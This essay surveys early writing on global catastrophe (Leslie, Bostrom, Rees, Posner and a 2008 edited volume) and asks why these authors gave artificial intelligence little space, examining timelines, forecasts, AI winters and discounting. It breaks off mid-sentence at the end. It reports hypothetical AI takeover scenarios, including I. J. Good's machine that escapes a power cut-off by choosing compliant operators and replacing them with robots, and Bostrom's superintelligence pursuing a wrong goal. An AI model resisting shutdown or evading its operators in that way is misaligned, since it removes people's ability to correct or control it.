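# Why Early Writers on Global Catastrophe Treated Artificial Intelligence as a Remote or Minor Danger

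## How little the early catalogues said about AI

Between 1996 and 2009, a few writers published books and papers that listed events that might destroy humanity and tried to compare them. These early catalogues covered nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts, runaway global warming, particle accelerator accidents, and molecular nanotechnology, meaning proposed machines that would build things atom by atom. Almost all of them mention artificial intelligence (AI), usually briefly. Later readers have suggested several reasons for this brevity. The writers may have thought that capable AI was a long way off, or distrusted the field because its promises had twice gone unmet. The idea might have sounded like science fiction, or nobody could see the steps by which a computer would kill everyone, or the writers preferred hazards that had occurred before. These explanations don't all fit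 the same texts, and some are hard to reconcile with what the writers published.

For decades after the Second World War, scientists mostly warned about the one hazard they knew from their own work, according to Beard and Torres in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024). Physicists warned about the bomb, the marine biologist Rachel Carson about pesticides, and atmospheric scientists about the soot from burning cities. The catalogues instead covered many hazards together. Isaac Asimov, a biochemist better known for his science fiction, wrote a book-length survey of catastrophes in 1979, but Beard and Torres date the field itself from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom counted three serious books on the subject, by John Leslie, Martin Rees and Richard Posner, and one major paper, his own. A volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer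 Milan Cirkovic in 2008 makes a fifth text.

General optimism does not explain why these writers said so little about AI. By Bostrom's summary, Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and Rees thought the odds of surviving the twenty-first no better than even. Posner offered no number but called the risk "significant", and Bostrom himself thought any figure below 25 per cent misguided. Bostrom added that people who find the threats severe are presumably more likely to write books about them, so the sample may lean towards alarm.

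### What the words mean

The AI at issue was *human-level AI* or *superintelligence*, not the software of the time. Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means a machine much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving Good described how superintelligence might arise, in a passage that Tegmark quotes in *Life 3.0* (2017). Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

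When an intelligence explosion starts is a separate question from how fast it runs. In their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) pointed out that a person can believe computers will take a long time to match average human reasoning and still believe that the jump from there to radically superhuman intelligence will be quick.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, however terrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

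### Five texts

Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, published *The End of the World* in 1996. Ronald Bracewell reproduced its list of hazards in a review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie considered seven risks already well recognised, from nuclear war to disease, and AI is not one of them. He also listed nine man-made risks that he thought people often failed to recognise. "Disasters connected with computers" comes fourth among these, after unwillingness to rear children, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

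*The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an article written a month before the book came out, makes the entry clearer. Leslie put "grey goo", the scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume the biosphere, two or three centuries away. He did not see AI as a remote danger, since he named ordinary, full-sized computers as the main threat in the near future, but he gave them only about 110 words. He wrote that computers controlled nuclear weapons to a degree that governments kept secret, and that they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. AI researchers often expected machines to overtake humans during the coming century, and several thought it might be good if machines then replaced everybody. Leslie objected that a computer, no matter how smart, might never be conscious, in which case it would have no life worth living. Of these dangers, the abstract of his *Risking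 human extinction* (1999) mentioned only computers replacing humans entirely.

The next catalogue was a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who had trained in computer science as well as philosophy. It mentions AI several times under different headings, and the main entry on AI is fourth in a list of eleven.

Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist who was then Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in Britain in May 2003; the American edition was titled *Our Final Hour*. The book touches on AI, for example in remarks on the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, but the article he wrote to announce it does not. That article, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, appeared in April 2003 and warned of engineered airborne viruses, of drugs and implants that might change human character, and of embittered loners in a world open to new "bio" or "cyber" threats. By "cyber" Rees meant people doing harm through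 computers, and he compared his imagined attacker to someone who designs computer viruses. He did not mention machines with aims of their own. The article has only about 900 words, so the omission is weak evidence of what Rees believed, but the article does show which dangers he chose to present to a general academic readership.

Posner (2004), an American appeals court judge and legal scholar, included AI among the possible disasters he weighed in *Catastrophe*, alongside global warming and bioterrorism. The book's description at the shop Labyrinth Books ends its list of possible extinction events with "even conquest by superintelligent robots". The word "even" suggests that the writer expected readers to find the robots the hardest item to believe. Peter (2005), in a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog also titled *Catastrophe*, praised Posner's survey of the risks but was disappointed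 at how little attention AI got.

By contrast, the 2008 volume, published in July, gives AI its own chapter, written by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. At 38 pages, it is the second longest of the thirteen chapters on particular hazards, after nuclear terrorism at 48 pages, while nanotechnology has 23. The editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, warned readers not to take page counts as a measure of how seriously they regarded a risk. They wrote that AI was neither an ongoing nor an imminent catastrophic risk, and that it was more controversial than pandemics as a cause for concern. Yet over the long term they thought it one of the main challenges to humanity's future, and arguably the main one. Rees's five-page foreword has three sentences on AI. The Bayesian Investor Blog's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review from that September, calls Yudkowsky's chapter probably the most important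 in the book, since few people trying to build AI seemed to understand the possibilities it describes.

The early catalogues did not all neglect AI equally. The neglect was plainest in Posner's book and Rees's article, but the largest catalogue, from 2008, did not neglect the subject.

### Length and rank in Bostrom's 2002 list

It is tempting to read a short entry as a low opinion. Bostrom's paper allows a direct check, because it both ranks its hazards and describes each one. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. "Crunches" leave humanity alive but permanently stuck. In a "shriek" some advanced future civilisation does arise, but it realises only a narrow band of what would have been desirable, and in a "whimper" such a civilisation gradually loses what people value. He put the eleven bangs in rough order of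 how probably each would cause extinction, and said that he meant the order as a basis for discussion more than as a firm claim. Counting the words under each heading, without the reference numbers, gives approximately this:

| Rank | Hazard | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 335 |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | 150 |
| 3 | The world is a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down | 200 |
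| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | 90 |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | 215 |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | 260 |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | 220 |
| 8 | Physics disasters | 275 |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | 55 |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | 170 |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | 65 |

Superintelligence gets between four and five per cent of the words in the list, more than only natural disease and runaway warming. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology gets nearly four times as many. But the length of an entry is a poor guide to how seriously Bostrom took the risk. Physics disasters get three times as many words as superintelligence and stand four places below it, even though the particular accidents he described seemed impossible to him under the best theories of the time. Nuclear war, in second place, gets little more than half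 the space of grey goo, in sixth.

Bostrom used the extra words in the nanotechnology entry mostly for explanation. He had to introduce robots the size of bacteria, argue that they would be easier to build than a defence against them, and describe two ways an arms race could end in war. In the superintelligence entry he made one point, that programmers might give a machine the wrong goals, for instance by making a subgoal the overriding goal. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. For everything else he referred the reader to other literature, with eight references in the entry's 90 words.

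Bostrom also spread AI over more than one category. A flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its mistaken goals appears again among the shrieks, in a single sentence. The shrieks also include a human mind that is copied into a computer and improves itself until it dominates everyone, and a small group that seizes the world by choosing the first superintelligence's goals. Bostrom judged that the shrieks had substantial probability. AI's fourth place among the bangs therefore understates how much of the danger in the paper involves thinking machines.

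Brevity needs an explanation of its own, and low concern is only one candidate. For Bostrom in 2002 it is a poor one.

### Stated reasons, inferred reasons, and three kinds of dismissal

A *stated reason* is one that a writer gave in print, and an *inferred reason* is one that somebody else supplied. An early example of an inferred reason appears in the 2005 review of Posner, where Peter guessed that Posner "probably" passed quickly over AI because he was an expert in law and economics, and AI was an engineering problem that better laws would be unlikely to solve. The guess is reasonable, but it rests on Posner's profession and not on anything he wrote about AI. The same reasoning would also apply to asteroids, which law and economics cannot deflect, yet Posner wrote about them.

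Writers seldom explain what they leave out, so we can often only infer why they said little about AI. We can test a proposed reason by checking whether it also fits how the same writer treated other hazards.

A second confusion in the later discussion is that "they didn't take AI seriously" can mean at least three things. A hazard may be *remote* (far off in time), *improbable*, or *minor* (likely to do little harm if it happened). Leslie thought grey goo was remote. Bostrom thought an asteroid strike was improbable, though a big enough one would kill everybody. In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, moderate global warming was neither remote nor improbable, but it was endurable, and so minor compared with extinction. The 2008 volume's editors thought AI was fairly remote but possibly the largest challenge of all.

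An unlikely danger is easily confused with a distant one because a probability means little without a period attached. Suppose a hazard has a 1 per cent chance of striking this century and a 50 per cent chance of striking within five centuries. Someone who asks about the present century, as Rees did, will call it improbable, while someone who asks about the next five, as Leslie did, will call it as likely as not, even though they agree on every fact. In 2009 Bostrom put a similar challenge to people who doubted that technology would transform the human condition, asking if they doubted that such changes could ever happen or only doubted the timing. Doubts about timing also differ greatly depending on whether the expected wait is fifty years, two hundred or ten thousand.

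Bostrom had already offered a broader explanation in 2002, when he asked why scholars had done so little systematic work on existential risks of any kind. He complained that they had written more about the life of the dung fly. He suggested three causes, qualifying each with "may". The first was that many of the gravest risks came from future technologies that people had only recently begun to understand. The second was that the subject was unavoidably speculative and cut across disciplines. The third was that people disliked thinking hard about something so depressing.

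Bostrom offered these causes to explain why academics avoided the whole subject, not why those who did take it up wrote less about one hazard than another. The second and third can hardly explain the neglect of AI in particular, since nanotechnology was just as speculative and extinction by nanobots is just as grim. The first is more promising, because a writer who cannot tell when a technology will arrive, or what it will look like, has less to say about it. But molecular nanotechnology did not exist in 2002 either, and Bostrom still wrote 335 words about it.

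## Long or unknown timelines

Posner is the clearest example of a writer who set AI aside because it was far off. In *The Big One*, a review for economists, Parson (2007) describes how Posner narrowed his list of hazards. Posner dropped earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics because he thought they were too small to count as true catastrophes. He dropped self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent machines because "decades of scientific advance would be needed" before either became a real threat. Most of his book covers four other hazards.

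Posner's own sentences on AI are less definite than Parson's summary. Stone (2005) quoted several of them in *Anti-Prognostication*, a review for the University of Miami's law journal. Posner started from chess, a game modelled on war, and wrote that robots "several generations from now" might be able to beat any nation in a war. He thought the obstacle to a computer with the abilities of a human brain was software, not hardware. By "generations" Posner may have meant human generations, which would be something like seventy-five years or more. He may instead have meant generations of robots, which could be thirty or forty years, since the roboticist Hans Moravec allowed about a decade for each.

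According to Stone, Posner argued that nanotechnology lay far in the future, which left plenty of time to learn more about it before responding. Parson attributed much the same reasoning about AI to Posner. The vague forecast about robots is in Posner's own words, but the argument for waiting comes from his reviewers' accounts.

Other reviewers described Posner's view differently. Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, listed superintelligent robots among Posner's examples of real and growing risks, along with asteroids and bioterrorism. A reviewer for Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, thought the prospect disturbed Posner. Both quoted his line that such robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile with Parson's, since Posner could find the scenario horrible and still think it too early to study.

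Stone reported that Posner wanted law students to show proficiency in a natural science and wanted a special court of scientifically educated judges, and presented both as responses to AI, among other risks. This counts a little against Peter's guess that Posner passed over AI because law had nothing to offer.

Posner's test for including a hazard makes his reason look weaker. The first chapter of *Catastrophe* begins with extreme catastrophes that have a more than negligible probability of occurring "in this century". A danger that needed four or five decades of research from 2004 would arrive around 2050, halfway through the century. To exclude AI by that test, Posner would have had to think it almost impossible before 2100, which is a stronger claim than "decades" or "several generations".

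The reason Parson reported combines a forecast that dangerous AI is decades away with a judgement that something decades away can wait. People sometimes add that nobody knows the date, so there is nothing to plan for. But a person can accept the forecast and reject the rest. The security specialist Bruce Schneier signed a 2023 statement that listed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he then agreed with three other commentators that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. That view is close to Posner's forecast, and Schneier signed anyway, although he later wished he had paid more attention to the word "extinction".

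### The forecasts on offer

Writers cataloguing global dangers around 2000 could find definite dates for human-level AI, mostly from enthusiasts. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, explained his estimate in more detail. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that experience with robot vision programs suggested to him that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to match the human retina, roughly the power of an average supercomputer at the time. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand such supercomputers. Machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most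 of the century. At that rate, an average supercomputer would close the ten-thousandfold gap in about 27 years. Moravec allowed more time, writing that hardware should match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years.

Two years later, Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* turned this into a schedule for complete robots. Mass-produced, general-purpose machines would appear between 2000 and 2010, followed by three more generations of about a decade each. In about fifty years, robots would surpass humanity "in mind and body". Stone argued that Posner had overestimated the difficulty of the software, and cited a slightly earlier date from Moravec, 2030 or 2040, for computers capable of reasoning.

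On this point Posner had the stronger argument, or at least Stone did not refute him. Stone relied on Moravec and on the mathematician Alan Turing, who held that a computer could in principle reproduce every feature of the brain relevant to thought. If Turing was right, a suitable program is possible, but he did not show how long it would take to write. Moravec's calculation about the retina concerns how fast a machine must run, and the result would be the same whether the programming took ten years or two hundred.

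Ray Kurzweil made his best-known predictions in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), published a year after Posner's book. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and he predicted that the "singularity" would come in 2045. This was his term for a rupture in history caused by runaway machine intelligence.

Polls of larger groups also came too late for Posner to use. In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. Of 123 people who answered a question there about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years", 41 per cent chose "never" and 18 per cent expected it within fifty years. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on general-purpose AI, and most of them expected human-level AI in the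 coming decades. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2150.

These results differ so much partly because the questions did. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a stiff requirement, and a respondent who doubted that machines could be creative or conscious might well answer "never". The audiences differed too. People who travel to a conference on general-purpose AI are presumably more inclined to think that it is coming. If the Dartmouth poll is a fair guide to the mainstream of the field, then Posner's forecast was ordinary for its time. (Why the mainstream held that view has a lot to do with the field's earlier failed predictions.)

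### Two true statements from one forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster in 2005 gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving later or never. If the probability grows evenly between 2030 and 2070, it rises by one percentage point a year and reaches 35 per cent by 2055.

The forecaster gives a 65 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives after 2055 or not at all, so she can now say that it is probably more than fifty years away. She can also say that there is a one in ten chance of it within 25 years. Both statements follow from the same beliefs. But an editor who heard only the first might leave AI out of a book on this century's dangers, while one who heard the second would probably want a chapter on it.

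A forecast like this can easily include doubts about whether human-level AI is possible at all. The forecasting website The Uncertain Future let visitors build their own estimates, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* page told those who suspected that human-level AI was impossible to enter a probability for that. If the forecaster puts "never" at 20 per cent, 30 per cent is left for dates after 2070. If she puts it at 45 per cent, only 5 per cent is left. The 10 per cent by 2030 stays the same in both cases. So someone can strongly doubt that human-level AI will ever be built and still have to take seriously the chance that it arrives in the next few decades.

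How much a delay costs depends on how long the safeguards take. Suppose they need 25 years of work, and that people carry on at the same pace whatever happens in the meantime. The forecaster's numbers then give:

| Work begins | Safeguards ready | Chance, as judged in 2005, that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2030 | 10% |
| 2015 | 2040 | 20% |
| 2025 | 2050 | 30% |
| 2035 | 2060 | 40% |

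The weak point in the case for waiting is the assumption that nobody will speed up AI development. If there were clear warning twenty or thirty years before AI arrived, people could wait for it and lose very little. But anyone who wants to wait needs a reason to think the warning will come early enough, and "AI is decades away" isn't one.

### Whether a distant danger can wait

There is a decent case for Posner's choice to worry about asteroids and postpone work on AI. An asteroid could strike in any year, so every year without a defence carries the same small risk, whereas a machine that needs decades of research carries almost no risk until the research is well advanced. By the estimate Parson gives, a ten-kilometre asteroid strikes the Earth only once every 50 to 100 million years, a far longer average wait than anyone has proposed for AI. But because the risk from AI was not spread evenly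 over the years, postponing work on it for ten years in 2004 was less reckless than a comparison of average waits suggests.

People who start early may also prepare for the wrong technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early writing on AI risk, gives examples. It quotes a writer named Cade, who predicted in 1966 that building a superhuman thinking machine would take a major national effort and that governments would eventually surrender national policy to it. Private companies instead built the most capable systems and sold access to the public, so a safety plan written in 1966 for government computing projects would have needed major revision. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz went further and doubted that a "merely intelligent" person could predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do.

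Designing an ethical machine might require answers to philosophical problems that people had failed to solve in 2,500 years. In 1982 Irving Good, who had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, wrote that one approach was to build the ultraintelligent machine anyway and then ask it to solve those problems. This extreme form of waiting would require the builders to trust the machine before they had the answers that were supposed to make it trustworthy.

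Good had argued for an early start twelve years before. In 1970 he wrote that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. His argument didn't depend on how the machine worked inside. Early work can evidently produce arguments that remain relevant, like Good's, as well as predictions that become outdated, like Cade's, though it isn't easy to tell them apart at the time.

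Posner argued for starting early on catastrophes in general. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, the fourth chapter of *Catastrophe*, he took "modest comfort" in the danger being greater several decades later, because this left time to prepare. He went on, "But we must begin." This seems hard to reconcile with leaving AI alone. Perhaps he saw his reforms to legal education and the courts as the beginning, since they would help with any technical hazard, and such a start would at least suit a slow-moving danger.

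Posner also treated waiting differently when the hazard was a particle accelerator. According to Stone, he thought Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York should postpone a planned upgrade to its collider while physicists did more research on its safety. Some people feared the upgrade might set off a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Waiting there meant delaying the dangerous activity until people understood it, whereas for nanotechnology and AI it meant delaying the safety work while the dangerous activity went ahead. The argument that more time brings more knowledge supports delaying the activity much better than delaying the safety work, because engineers working on the technology also use the extra time.

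Posner could have appealed to discounting, the practice in economics of giving a future harm less weight the further away it is. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's figure that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Over fifty years the effect is much smaller. Since 1.05 to the fiftieth power is about 11.5, a harm in 2054 would carry roughly a twelfth of the weight of the same harm in 2004.

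His collider figures show how little this does to remove AI from the list. Posner valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion. He assumed, for the sake of argument, a one in ten million chance per year that the existing collider would cause it, and over the machine's ten-year life this came to an expected cost of about $500 million after discounting. Now suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that superintelligent machines kill everyone in 2054:

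$600 trillion × 1/100,000 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $520 million

By Posner's own valuation, a chance this small, fifty years away, matters about as much as the collider risk, to which he gave many pages. He acknowledged, as Rosen notes, that his collider figures were arbitrary, and no one can tell from an expected cost whether work done in 2004 would have reduced the danger. But distance in time alone clearly doesn't justify studying the collider and skipping artificial intelligence.

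### Dates that nobody knows

A writer might also skip AI because nobody can put a date or a probability on it. Posner didn't accept this reasoning about the climate. According to Stone, he thought that no one could assign a probability to abrupt global warming, and so no one could calculate its expected cost. He still wanted a tax on emissions, partly to push companies to develop cleaner technology. Parson endorsed the general principle that scientific uncertainty should usually lead people who dislike risk to do more, because it widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions.

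Peter's review of Posner raised an objection to this argument that also applies to AI. He agreed that the argument works if people disagree only about how wide a forecast's range should be, but said it may fail if they disagree about which model to use and the people raising the alarm have ignored models with reassuring results. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all looked forward to thinking machines or at least thought them very likely, and none of them had much incentive to publish a model in which such machines never arrived. A cautious reader in 2004 could reasonably have given less weight to their early dates.

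Marking down a 30 per cent chance might leave 10 per cent, or 3, but getting to a negligible number takes positive evidence that AI cannot come soon. Not knowing the date isn't such evidence. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a reviewer of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* wrote that any prediction about strong AI is "fraught with uncertainty" because we don't understand what we mean by "intelligence", but added that it might not be so far away and that most experts expected it before the end of the century.

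### How the dates have fared

Hardware met Moravec's 1993 requirement well within his fifty-year limit. In 2002 the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at about 36 trillion operations per second, more than three times what he thought a whole brain needed. Estimates of the requirement also rose. By 1998 Moravec had raised his to a hundred trillion, and Bostrom thought the figure might be as high as a hundred quadrillion. The fastest supercomputer passed a quintillion in 2022, ten times Bostrom's number. When Posner wrote in 2004 that hardware was not the problem, he was right by Moravec's original estimate, and hardware has since met the higher estimates too.

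The software took longer, but not several human generations. Stone thought war was more like poker, in which players hide their cards, than like chess. In 2005 he quoted a writer who judged that poker programs had a long way to go before they could challenge an expert at the no-limit game. A program called Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit poker in January 2017. By December 2026, AI systems could hold long conversations on almost any subject, write and correct substantial computer programs, and prove new mathematical theorems. No program did any of these things at all well when Posner was writing, although computers had occasionally helped to prove theorems.

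AI systems have not reached everything on the forecasters' lists. People still do a great deal of intellectual work themselves, so human-level AI in the full sense has not clearly arrived, and no system outclasses the best human minds in practically every field. Robots lag behind software. Moravec's mass-produced universal robot did not appear between 2000 and 2010, when most home robots were vacuum cleaners. He had expected machines to begin with physical tasks and work up to thought, but they developed in closer to the opposite order. He predicted that machines would surpass humanity around 2045, a date that has yet to come.

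Vinge's deadline passed in 2023. Whether he was right depends on how one reads "the technological means". By then companies had the computers and the basic training methods behind the systems of 2026, and these were arguably the means, or an early form of them. The human era did not end shortly afterwards, so he was too early about that, at least. But his error now looks smaller than that of anyone at Dartmouth who answered "never" because they thought machines would not get far.

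AI researchers have moved their own forecasts to earlier dates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a harder standard than human-level AI. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, answers to the same question had put the 50 per cent date at 2060. A thirteen-year shift in a single year suggests that researchers had been surprised and that neither date is very reliable.

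Posner's forecast has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. According to Parson's summary, he expected that AI would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. Twenty-two years have now passed, and the forecast may turn out to be correct. But decades was much less time than it sounds, because the reforms he proposed, such as a new kind of training for lawyers, would have taken about as long to have any effect.

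### Rees on the timescale

Martin Rees has returned to the question several times since *Our Final Century*. Nearly ten years after that book, while helping to set up a centre in Cambridge for the study of existential risks, he gave an interview to the website io9 that covered several dangers, including advanced AI. Rees declined to choose one technology as the most worrying because it was too hard to judge, saying "we just don't know". He still wanted the new centre to find out more about all of them.

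In May 2015, Rees made a similar argument in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015). He wrote that scientists are "rotten forecasters" and often do worse than science fiction writers. Smartphones would have seemed magical only twenty years earlier, so he argued that anyone looking several decades ahead should stay open to developments that sound incredible.

That same year, in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that the disagreement about AI "is basically about the timescale". He thought few people doubted that machines would surpass more and more human abilities, but the cautious expected this to take centuries and others expected decades. He also imagined a computer that developed a mind of its own, got into the internet and treated humans as an encumbrance, a danger well beyond the human attackers he had warned of in his 2003 article.

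Rees was mostly right about the disagreement, but he left out people who reject the whole comparison. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. This objection has nothing to do with dates. In reply to such arguments, IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* points out that a machine could exceed people in every relevant kind of intelligence.

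In his 2018 book *On the Future*, Rees used both of the timescales he had described. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the book at length in a critical review, *On the Future by Rees*. In one passage, Rees has no confidence that the dominant intelligences "a few centuries hence" will feel any emotional connection with us. In another, he suggests that if present trends continue, some people now alive might have their thoughts and memories downloaded into a machine, which would have to happen within about a century. Hanson thought Rees underrated how slowly human minds and institutions change.

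Rees (2023) wrote in *The Era of Global Risk* that computers double their power every two years. That is a thousandfold increase over twenty years, the same rate Moravec projected forward in 1993.

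## The AI winters and deference to AI researchers

Most of the people polled at Dartmouth in 2006 thought that fully human-like machines were more than fifty years away or would never come. AI researchers had been promising thinking machines since the 1950s and had repeatedly missed their own deadlines. A catastrophe writer could come to ignore AI either by inferring from this record that such machines were unlikely to arrive soon, or by asking AI researchers, many of whom were doubtful, and accepting their judgment.

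### Promises, failures and cuts

In 1950 Alan Turing made a fairly modest forecast, quoted in American Heritage, that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first programs that manipulated symbols instead of numbers, were bolder. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. By 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years.

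Machine translation was the first big embarrassment. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and newspapers announced a "bilingual machine". Twelve years and about $20 million later, a committee advising the US government found that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and the government stopped funding the work.

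Britain reassessed AI in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. Its main part is a survey by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, who spent two months reading and corresponding for the Science Research Council. He found that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised", and he mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program that has 30 options at each of ten steps must choose among about 590 trillion sequences. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer a thousand times as fast can look only two steps further ahead. Programs avoided the explosion only when people gave them detailed knowledge of the particular problem, which weakened the hope of a general method.

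Lighthill also made the argument from missed deadlines explicitly. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s and might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised comparing past predictions with past performance before believing new ones. British funding for AI then shrank for almost a decade.

People now call such periods AI winters. The phrase dates from 1984, when researchers at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence warned that business had become too excited about AI and compared the likely crash to a nuclear winter. The excitement was about expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One saved the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million over six years, and by 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars on AI.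 But the programs could not learn, were expensive to update and made absurd mistakes on unusual cases. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. The US defence research agency cut its AI budget, and a Japanese project to build machines that could converse and reason ended in 1992 without meeting its goals.

Historians disagree about how many winters there were. Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field grew steadily through the 1970s. The leading society for AI researchers had 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey came out and about 3,500 five years later. In a later column for the same publication, Haigh reserves the term "AI winter" for the two-decade slump that followed the expert-systems boom. If he is right about its length, every early catalogue from Leslie's to the 2008 volume came out during the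 slump or just as it was ending.

In those years many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence", partly because it put off investors and made people think of wild-eyed dreamers. They called their work machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems instead. This gave outsiders a distorted view of the field's record, because methods that worked tended to lose the AI label. As Bostrom said in 2006, people stopped calling something AI once it became useful and common enough.

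By 2004 the record also included many late successes. A program settled an open problem in algebra in 1996, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Lighthill had judged the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, to read the handwritten amounts on cheques. The forecasters had been badly wrong about dates, but that didn't show that what they forecast was impossible.

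### Who cited the failures

Sceptics used the argument in public. In the middle of the decade, the computer scientist Peter Kassan opened a critique in *Skeptic* magazine by saying that experts had predicted for decades that human-level AI would come soon, yet it still seemed far off.

The argument is much harder to find in the catalogues. Leslie doubted in 1996 whether computers could be conscious, but he raised this as an objection to welcoming them. He did not use it to dispute the researchers' forecasts, and on timing he deferred, if anything, to the optimists. Posner's reason, in Parson's summary, was that much of the science was still to be done. He may also have been thinking of the AI winters, but that is an inference. When Rees called scientists "rotten forecasters" in 2015, he was arguing for staying open to surprises. Bostrom's 2006 remark suggests that he thought the field's bad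 reputation was partly undeserved.

Yudkowsky (2006) is the clear exception. He brought up the broken promises in the first paragraph of a draft of his chapter for the 2008 volume and used them to argue that AI was more dangerous than people thought.

### How much fifty years of failure proves

Suppose a writer in 2004 knew nothing about AI except that people had been trying to build it since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and had not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. It assumes that every year brings the same chance of success, that nobody knows what the chance is, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiply the chances of failure for *m* years in succession and most of the terms cancel, which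 leaves a simple formula for at least one success in that time:

chance of success within *m* years = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Under Laplace's rule, 48 years of failure between 1956 and 2004 leave a 30/79 chance of success within another thirty years, or about 38 per cent, and a 96/145 chance by 2100, or about 66 per cent. On this rule, half a century of failure is no reason to leave AI out of a book about this century.

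These figures are too high, though. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, pointed out that the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent within ten. Hardly any ambitious research goes that fast. Davidson kept the structure of the rule but let the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, the formula becomes *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He based this range on comparable efforts, including eleven ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to complete, and described all of this evidence as fairly weak.

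His own forecasts started from 2020. Applied to 2004, his formula gives:

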